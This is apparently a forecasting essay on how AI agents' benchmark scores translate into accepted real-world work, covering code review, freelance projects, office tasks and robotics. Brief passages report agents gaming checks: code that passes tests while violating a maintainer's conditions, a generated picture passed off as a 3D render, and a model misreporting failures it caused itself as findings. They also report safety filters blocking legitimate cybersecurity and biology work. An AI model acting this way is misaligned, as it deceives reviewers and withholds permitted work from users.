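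METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) gives some idea of how much work a rejected patch still needs. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original authors to do the average task from scratch. These are rough guesses about four patches, but they suggest that many rejected patches are worth keeping.

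According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, a co-author of the 2026 study, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly. Going from a horizon of 8 minutes to one of 50 takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. But the horizon on the tests would keep growing too, and if both grow at the same rate, accepted work stays 8 to 16 months behind passed tests. A forecaster could use that lag instead of a percentage discount if the rates are equal, but METR's trend data are too noisy to show whether they are.

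### Models released since the study

The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest work is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and listed what would stop them from merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that has any of those problems scores zero, and the others earn points for quality.

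One task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning in a program should go through. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so the code would pass an ordinary test. It violates the maintainer's conditions because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

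Opus 4.8 had the best scores at launch in June 2026, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. Since each set contains the previous one, the scores imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. These estimates are approximate because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best reasoning setting. A maintainer could find the same model nearly ready or nearly useless, depending on which tasks she gave it.

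FrontierCode can't provide a new value for c because Lu and colleagues did not publish a tests-only score for the same patches. The final judgments also come from tests and an AI model applying the maintainers' criteria, not from maintainers reviewing each patch. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that different models ran in different harnesses, which makes small differences between them hard to interpret.

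### Merge rates in real projects

Maintainers have accepted or rejected large numbers of agents' pull requests since 2025, and many of those decisions are public. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 of these pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% |
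| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% |

The combined merge rate is 71%, but Codex accounts for most of the requests, and without it the rate is 51%. Documentation changes were merged most often (84%), and bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%) least often. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that Codex's acceptance rate was high and stable across task types. The kind of task therefore doesn't explain its lead, but the products' workflows might. If one product lets the user inspect a patch before opening a pull request and another opens the request when work starts, the first will have a higher merge rate even with the same model.

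These rates are far above the 23% of attempts that METR's maintainers accepted, but the two numbers measure different things. Many bad attempts never become pull requests, agents can often revise a patch after comments, and some projects hardly check what they merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Merge rates can also understate the quality of agents' work. The same paper cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers close others because they duplicate existing work, or never get round to reviewing them.

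Comparing agents with people helps here, as it did for METR. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared their pull requests in 256 projects. Maintainers merged 2,302 of 4,563 from agents (50%) and 2,386 of 3,132 from people (76%). The agents' rate is about two thirds of the human rate, fairly close to METR's corrected 0.58. I wouldn't rely on the similarity, since the people and agents may have worked on very different problems.

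Merge rates also depend on who submits the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that among developers who own much of a project's code, maintainers merged 89.7% of the requests written without AI and about 73% of those written with it. Among developers who owned none of the code, the order reversed, and maintainers merged 78.4% of the requests written without AI and up to 84.8% of those written with it.

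Acceptance also varies with a project's history with an agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects accepted 37% of agents' performance fixes if they had never seen the agent before, and 70% if they had already merged 20 or more of its requests. Projects may come to trust an agent as they use it, but projects where an agent does badly also stop using it, and these data can't separate the two effects. Either way, an acceptance rate from experienced users will be too high for a firm in its first month with an agent.

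Merge rates are also a poor measure of progress over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the merge rate peaked at 68.2% in the third of four quarters but showed no sustained change. People may give better agents harder tasks, which would keep the rate flat while the agents improved.

### From a pass rate to a range

Suppose a firm plans to use an agent that passes 70% of a cleaned-up set of small Python bug fixes, and wants to know how many of 100 attempts its reviewers will accept without changes. METR's average c gives 41 after the correction and 28 before it. The variation between projects gives a rough idea of how far off those averages could be. The estimates below assume that each project's pass rate was near the overall 58% and that the 68% control rate held in each.

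| Reviewers similar to those of | Accepted, corrected | Accepted, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 48 | 32 |
| METR's average | 41 | 28 |
| pytest | 18 | 12 |

The firm wants to predict its own reviewers' decisions, so it should use the uncorrected column and forecast 12 to 32 acceptances, with 28 as a starting point. Feedback could change the forecast more than anything in the table. If the reviewers accept 28 of 70 passing tasks and the agent then repairs half of the 42 they send back, the total rises to 49. The repair rate of one-half is an assumption, and METR's study has no data on it.

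The arithmetic multiplies the pass rate by c, but a forecaster could instead subtract METR's 24.2 points from it. At a pass rate of 70%, the corrected estimates are similar, 41% by multiplying and 46% by subtracting. At 90% they are 52% and 66%, and at 20% subtraction gives a negative number. The results for METR's five models don't establish which method is right, so a forecast for a much stronger model should allow for both.

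The discount is even less reliable on a different benchmark. The human patches in METR's 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in its 2025 comparison. Reviewers in the 2025 comparison also required tests and documentation, and they accepted none of the four passing patches. Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, but larger changes give reviewers more to object to, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence from real projects that maintainers merge them less often. Applying the discount to a FrontierCode score would count many of a maintainer's objections twice, because the score already includes them.

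An estimate of c may not hold for newer models, even on the same benchmark. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had nearly equal pass rates but clearly different code quality, so no single c was right for both in 2025. Training the next model on maintainers' criteria could raise c, and training it harder on passing tests could lower it.

The firm can replace METR's number with its own after a few days of reviewing. Its reviewers would judge 50 of the agent's patches that passed the tests, mixed with 20 human patches the firm has already merged, without knowing which are which. If they accept 25 of the agent's 50, c is 0.5 with a 95% range of about 0.37 to 0.63, and the forecast for 100 new attempts becomes 26 to 44 acceptances. The acceptance rate for the human patches shows whether a low c reflects the agent or the reviewers.

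## Testing whether scores carry over to long and multimodal work

A firm that has measured how often its reviewers accept small Python fixes still knows little about how an agent would handle an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. Such projects can take people days and are often multimodal, meaning they involve images, sound, video or 3D models as well as text. Forecasters usually have an agent's scores on other tasks. To find out how well those scores predict performance on long, multimodal projects, they can compare the results of several agents tested on both kinds of work.

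### Measuring transfer

Suppose five agents have taken a benchmark and then done projects for paying clients. The numbers here are invented.

| Agent | Benchmark pass rate | Accepted by clients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| B | 74% | 34% | 40 |
| C | 70% | 24% | 46 |
| D | 62% | 20% | 42 |
| E | 50% | 10% | 40 |

To compare the order, rank the agents in each column and calculate Spearman's rank correlation,

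ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only A and B change places here, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Kendall's τ counts pairs instead. The benchmark puts nine of the ten possible pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both formulas need a small adjustment when agents tie.

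The pass rates are much further off in level, exceeding the acceptance rates by 43.6 points on average. A forecaster with these results can subtract 43.6 points from the next agent's pass rate. For the five agents used to calculate that average, the corrected forecasts are off by 3.5 points on average. The largest error is for agent A, with a forecast of 36.4% and a result of 30%. A forecaster can therefore remove the error the agents share by using both rates from a few agents. The correction will work for a sixth agent only if its gap is similar.

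Studies often summarise level errors with R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as predicting the average result for every agent, and negative for worse forecasts. In this example, the correction raises R² from far below zero to 0.78.

A high rank correlation can also mislead if the agents were released over several years. Almost any test would rank a 2026 agent above a 2023 one, so including both raises ρ without showing that the test can distinguish the two agents a buyer is choosing between. Comparing agents released within a few months of each other is harder and more useful.

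### When the harness or the tasks change

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* predicted each agent's result on a whole benchmark from its results on some of the tasks, and found that rankings hold up better than scores. The tests varied how much the predicted agents differed from the ones used to make the prediction. One left out a single agent at a time, another left out every agent that used a particular harness, and a third predicted each new agent's result from agents that had joined the leaderboard earlier.

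With the best method of choosing tasks in each test, ρ stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. R² was 0.90 when the study left out one agent at a time, 0.65 when it used an unfamiliar harness, and 0.54 when it left out a random fifth of the agents. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website use, R² was negative for unfamiliar harnesses, while ρ stayed above 0.90.

The study also found that the ranking can be obtained with 44% to 70% fewer tasks by running only those that between 30% and 70% of past attempts have solved. A task separates agents best when half of them pass it, and does little to separate them when nearly all pass or fail. But a firm should not use an agent's pass rate on this selection to forecast how much work it will finish, because the selection leaves out the easy and the very hard tasks.

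*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, led by Dhaval Patel of IBM, discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked the teams on a public leaderboard and again on a hidden evaluation with different tasks. For 20 teams in the planning track, the rank correlation (ρ) between the two was 0.69, and the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation. For 13 teams in the execution track, ρ was −0.13.

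The paper calls the negative correlation only suggestive, and with 13 teams the 95% range runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is firmer, but the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied, and luck could easily reorder teams with similar scores. The competition supports expecting a moderate correlation and lower scores on new tasks, but because no operator took part, it doesn't support the paper's broader statement that aggregate scores fail to predict what an operator would see.

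Patel and his colleagues propose three tests of their position. The mildest holds back some tasks at random. A stricter one ranks agents on, say, chillers and checks the ranking on hydraulic pumps, and the strictest rewords the requests without changing their meaning. Their position would stand only if ρ fell below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, among other conditions. In a related benchmark that the paper reviews, the pass rate was 84.1% for tasks about bearings and 42.7% for tasks in the same format about motors, so pass rates can differ by about half even within a single trade.

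### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is much closer to paid work because it uses projects from the freelance market. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the material, and the developers cut 550 candidate projects to 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The 240 projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis.

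The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. The developers left out physical work, projects that need conversations with the client, and projects whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

An agent receives the client's brief and input files and produces the whole deliverable. Three evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the projects would agree on 94% of them.

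Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) gives examples of what the evaluators look at. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, along with photorealistic images of it. The ring by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, looked far better than those by earlier AI models but had crude, rounded prongs. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was malformed and had no textures. Fable 5 did best of the three AI models on these projects, but a client would still have rejected its work on every project shown.

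The best score has risen quickly, but the test conditions have changed along with the models.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | not reported |

In 2025 the models worked either from a command line or in a simulated desktop. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety put Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own coding products, and added a tool for controlling a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Each project could run for up to 24 hours. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which has higher prices and would have reached the $50 limit before finishing many projects.

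The July setup also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the files, compares them with the brief and asks for revisions until it approves the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to overrate their own work and that the critic improves the results. A buyer who gives the same model a brief in an ordinary chat window can therefore expect worse results.

Because of these changes, it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better conditions. The July results list new models run in the new setup alongside old models run in the old setups. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 6.3% and 8.3%, ran in similar conditions with $50 per project, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing either with the 2025 agents.

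The 41.3% comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that lists the top of the leaderboard on 10 November. The article mentions a 24-hour limit and a budget for each project, but doesn't give the budget's size or name the harness. Scale's July leaderboard, led by Fable 5 at 15.80%, supports the earlier part of the series. Until a technical account of the November run confirms the figure, a forecaster should treat it as second-hand, and as a result for the model, harness and budget together.

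If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, the 95% range is about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2, so chance alone can't explain the gap between them. Chance could easily explain the order of the next four models in November. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 17.9% and Gemini 4 Argon 17.1%. The first two are one project apart, and all four are within ten.

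An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that agents will do 41% of remote work, because the developers left some work out of the benchmark and the rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 building design equally. Scale AI reported that Manus, the best agent at launch, earned $1,720 from its successful projects. Manus passed 2.5% of the 240 projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value of $143,991. A forecast of spending on freelancers needs the rate by value, which may be lower than the headline rate if agents keep succeeding mainly on small jobs.

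Results also depend on the kind of work. The early successes were mostly in sound effects, separating voices from music, logos, advertising images, reports and data collection. Agents did badly when many files had to agree, for example when different views of a house had to match, so the same 41.3% would not suit both a logo studio and an architecture firm.

### An automated judge that got the order right and the level wrong

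The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to test whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge is an agent that opens both deliverables in the relevant programs, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work. The center tuned the judge's strictness on four earlier models until its pass rate matched the human evaluators' rate, then used it on two models that were not part of the tuning.

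| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Judge divided by human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge still ranked the models well, with ρ at 0.90. But the developers had tuned it to have almost no error in score level on the old models, so its low error there did not indicate how large the error would be on the new ones.

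The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge, like the agents it grades, is weak at using professional software. The judge would have to open the 3D project and examine the shapes to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake. If the Center is right, the judge's error may grow as models get better at producing work that looks finished. A judge that only looks at the picture will pass a polished fake, though it would fail a weak agent's truncated video.

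An automated judge's grades are good evidence that one model is better than another, but they show how often a model succeeds only after people have graded a sample of that model's work. If the judge passes 18% of a new model's projects, neither 18% nor 18% divided by last year's ratio of judge to human pass rates is a safe estimate of the true pass rate. People would have to check perhaps 50 of the deliverables, including some that the judge rejected.

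### Length did not predict difficulty

METR's time horizons are based on the observation that AI models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. If this held for freelance work, a forecaster could estimate a model's chance of success on a project from how long the project takes a person. The Center for AI Safety tried this for the July models and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. It concluded that the time-horizon model fits these projects poorly.

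The mixture of work seems to explain this. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a trained musician, but the agents could not do it. Digital art and programming can take a person many hours, while current models finish some of that work in minutes. Across such different jobs, human time measures how laborious the work is for people, which may have little to do with what stops an agent.

Length could still matter within one kind of work. Long projects may be harder than short ones among animations, and also among spreadsheets, while the combined data look flat because the kinds of work with longer projects happen to suit agents better. The July data include too few successes to settle this. Even Fable 5 had only 38, and dividing them by both length and type would leave many groups with one or none. For now, a forecaster probably learns more from knowing that a project needs consistent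 3D files than from knowing that it took 20 hours.

### Predicting freelance results from other benchmarks

New models usually get scores on narrower benchmarks before they get one on the Remote Labor Index. Three models have results on the Remote Labor Index and on two narrower benchmarks, FrontierSWE v2 for programming and AutomationBench for business workflows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports most of the scores on the two narrower benchmarks, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the AutomationBench score for Fable 5.1.

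| Model | FrontierSWE v2 | AutomationBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

All three columns put the models in the same order, but forecasts from the two narrower benchmarks would have been too low for Fable 5.2's Remote Labor Index rate. For both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, that rate was almost exactly 0.32 times the FrontierSWE score. Applying the same ratio to Fable 5.2 would have given a forecast of 22%. Using AutomationBench, where the ratio for the two older models averaged 0.54, would have given 28%. The reported rate was 41.3%.

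Two older models and one new one are too few to show how often this method fails. An unreported change in the harness or budget may explain some of the miss, but a jump like this is also plausible without one. Evaluators reject deliverables that are nearly good enough, so a modest improvement in quality across projects can make many of them acceptable at once. A forecaster using the ratios should have allowed for a result about twice the estimate, and presumably for one well below it too.

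The order in the table is also less reliable than it looks. Journal du Net compares GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on nine benchmarks, with Astra leading on five and Fable 5.1 on four. Astra led by seven projects on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, even though Fable 5.1 leads on AA-Briefcase, which imitates long office projects and so seems similar to freelance work. When models are this close, the predicted order depends largely on which benchmark is used.

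### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks should reduce the influence of any one of them. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which draws on dozens of benchmarks and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model a single ability θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty b and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

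1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A computer program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores, and Epoch then rescales the abilities for convenience. A model does not need a score on every benchmark, because the estimated difficulties make results from different sets of benchmarks comparable. Similarly, a school could compare two pupils who sat different exams if enough other pupils had sat both.

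The formula also shows that the same gap on the index can mean a large or small difference in scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 per point, a model at 150 would be expected to score 27% and one at 167 to score 67%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 200, the same two models would score about 1% and 4%. The index can therefore predict a model's score only on a benchmark whose difficulty and slope are known, and each workplace would need its own estimates of both.

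On Epoch's Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, the highest score as of September 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.67% and Astra 20.8%. Both measures rank Astra higher, as almost any two tests would for models released a year apart. Fable 5.1 scored below Astra on the Capabilities Index in September and on the Remote Labor Index in November.

Models released close together in late 2025 fit this pattern less well. In December 2025, Epoch's general index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5.2 second. On the Remote Labor Index, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, GPT-5.2 up to 2.50% and Claude Opus 4.5 3.75%. Those rates correspond to three, six and nine projects, too few to show that the order had reversed. Still, the leader on the general index had no visible advantage in freelance work.

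One reason to expect such differences to last is that a single ability score captures what the benchmarks have in common, and most public benchmarks test text, code, mathematics and science. Unusual skill at editing video or using design software therefore adds little to a model's score.

### A score of 65% on tasks that all failed

Epoch has also tested models on the work of its own staff. The project began when one researcher tried to automate his job and the agents failed every task, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes. It has since become the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the results for six models in five categories of task.

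Epoch grades each result with a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be comfortable giving the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

Some failures would have been serious if missed. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, made a chart too crowded to communicate much, while a human designer made a simple one. Models did better on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis.

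Hong and colleagues point out that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first. Another reason is that an agent can meet most requirements but complete few whole tasks. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task tends to fail several together, but the curve has the same general shape. A partial score can rise steadily for a long time while few whole tasks succeed, and then whole-task success can climb quickly.

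AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, publishes both the share of requirements a model meets and the share of tasks on which it meets all of them. Its projects imitate several weeks of office work, with the information scattered over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (2026) reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. The same model passed 15.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks have different projects and different rules for passing. On the Remote Labor Index, a client may accept work that misses a minor requirement, especially if the freelancer's version missed one too, so neither percentage can substitute for the other, even as a measure of full completion.

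Forecasters comparing later editions of the Automation Reports also need to check which tasks each one includes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test useful for finding what models still can't do, but it also holds the average down, so scores could stay flat across editions even as models improve. To track the share of Epoch's work that models can do, a forecaster would have to add the solved tasks back.

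Epoch ran the tests again in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on Epoch's own tasks, not even the two at the top of the Capabilities Index. However, Epoch had set aside solved work, so this result covers only the remaining tasks, not everything its staff do.

### How much context the agent receives

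The tests also differ in how much of the work is already done when the agent starts. Each prompt in GDPval, a set of tasks from many professions that OpenAI released in September 2025, contains everything the model needs. But an employee usually has to find out which spreadsheet is current, which email changed the plan and what the client meant by "the usual format".

SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that covers chips and AI, built GDPx partly in response. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. In one finance task, the agent works on a simulated private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* (2026) reports that the agent must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, and that nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law when GDPx came out.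 The best overall score at launch was 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

Missing context explains at most part of the difference between GDPval and GDPx scores, because GDPx also has harder tasks and stricter grading, and SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects advanced models to be most valuable. Some models lose points because their safety filters block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Those lost points matter to a biology company, since the filters would block its work too, but a law firm should look at scores that leave out those fields. Kan and colleagues publish such a version, but it also switches law and finance to partial credit, so its percentages are not the share of tasks a model finished.

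Changing the request while keeping the job the same gives better evidence on context. In the equipment-maintenance benchmark with the bearings and motors, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests were as vague as an operator's. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports p = 0.002 for the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Withholding the specialist tools cut completion from 80.8% to 25%. These results come from one narrow field, but they suggest that the wording of the request and the tools available can matter as much as a new generation of models.

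The Remote Labor Index lies between GDPval and GDPx in this respect. The agent gets a real client's brief and files but can't ask the client anything, and it doesn't have to search a company's records for the right version of a drawing. The index's automation rate is a better guide to how an agent would do as a freelancer with a clear order than as an employee who has to work out what is needed. A firm can estimate the difference by giving an agent the same 20 jobs in two separate runs, one with a complete brief and one with only the message a colleague would have received. If the agent finishes 10 jobs with the full brief and 5 without it, the firm should either halve its forecast or budget for someone to write the briefs.

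## Forecasting physical tasks from digital and simulated tests

In the tests so far, the agents produced only files. Physical tasks such as stacking bowls or loading a dishwasher also require a body, which makes real results harder to forecast from benchmark scores in two ways. Skill with text and code may not carry over to moving a robot, and skill with a simulated robot may not carry over to a real one.

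### From writing code to moving an arm

A language model produces text, so something has to turn that text into movement. *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic by Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), compared several ways to do this. A model could command the robot's movements step by step, write a program to control it, train a controller by trial and error, or instruct a pretrained robot policy, which is a system (usually a neural network) that turns camera images and instructions into joint movements. The study concluded that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model.

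In a simulated kitchen, models that moved a robot arm's gripper step by step completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they could use a pretrained policy, but still worse than the policy alone. The strongest models did help on tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself.

Those tests also left out delay. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model worked out its next command, because keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4. The results therefore show what a model could do if it were 200 to 400 times faster. Pausing inflates the results much less for an arm fixed to a table, which won't fall over while it waits.

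Physical contact with objects is harder to work around. In a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for crossing a warehouse without moving the packages. None of them put any laundry in the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. The robot moved boxes onto a shelf only by pressing them between its palms, without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a dish that the models knew was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once, which can't be undone the way most of a coding agent's bad edits can.

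Part of the problem is ordinary software, which can improve without a new model. The evaluator Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra use real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. Robocurve then changed the control software so that the model could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another response each time.

| Measure | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
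| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the two sets of controls were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the improvement in success rate is probably real. The time and cost differences are much larger. For the same model and task, a forecast based on the original controls would have been about four times too high on time and thirteen times too high on cost per attempt.

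### From a simulator to real hardware

Simulated objects behave according to numbers that somebody chose for friction, mass and contact. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (2026) gives examples of what simulations can miss. A Fauna Robotics robot could walk on almost every surface but not on a very high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot, but real people didn't. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time, and a simulator would show that wear only if someone had included it.

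Real cameras and joints are also slightly inaccurate, and the errors add up over a long movement. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy, DM0, that often sent unstable commands to real arms, so people had to watch it closely or step in. In simulation, the same commands would only have lowered its score.

RoboDojo is a benchmark from a group of universities including Hong Kong, Berkeley and Tsinghua. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones on three types of two-armed robot. After each real trial, a person puts the objects back, guided by a picture of the correct layout that the evaluation software overlays on the live camera image. In continuous work nobody resets the scene, so if a robot knocks over a bowl, its next attempt starts with the bowl on its side. A success rate from carefully reset trials will therefore probably be too high for continuous work.

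Resetting also limits the number of trials. RoboDojo's team completed 180 real trials of one policy in 202 minutes, but the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half for 160 trials on six robots, according to Understanding Robots. Fewer trials make a forecast less precise. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* shows that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 trials has a 95% range of 80.5% to 95.9%, and that narrowing the range to between 88.0% and 91.8% takes 1,030 trials. That many trials would take about 19 hours at RoboDojo's pace and almost ten days at Pantograph's.

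### How well simulated results predicted real ones

Since simulated trials are so much cheaper, researchers want to know how far they can replace real ones. The usual check is to run several policies in both settings and compare the success rates. If policy i succeeds at rate sᵢ in simulation and tᵢ on real robots, and s̄ and t̄ are the averages over all the policies, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

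The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, even if the simulated rates are all too high. Unlike a rank correlation, it takes the spacing between policies into account.

Neither kind of correlation shows how much a wrong ranking would cost. If simulation swaps two policies that succeed 50% and 51% of the time on real robots, a buyer who picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. Li and colleagues addressed this in SIMPLER, a 2024 project that recreated real test scenes in simulation, with a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. For each pair of policies,

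V(i, j) = |tᵢ − tⱼ| if simulation and reality put i and j in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise.

For each policy, take the largest V it has with any other policy, then average over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

The result is in points of real success, and 0 means that simulation got every pair right. Li and colleagues reported a strong correlation between simulated and real performance, but they had built each simulated scene to match a real one, an advantage forecasters rarely have.

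RoboDojo is closer to the forecaster's situation because its simulated tasks differ from its real ones. Ten policies had results in both settings in July 2026.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.91% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.52% | 3.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.18% | 3.9% |
| StarVLA-α | 3.24% | 1.7% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 2.96% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 1.53% | 1.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1.31% | 1.7% |
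| InternVLA-A1 | 1.08% | 7.2% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| DM0 | 0.05% | 0.0% |

Pearson's r and the rank correlation for these ten policies are both 0.63. With so few policies, the 95% range for r is about 0 to 0.9. Much of the correlation comes from π0.5, which did best in both settings, and without it r falls to 0.32.

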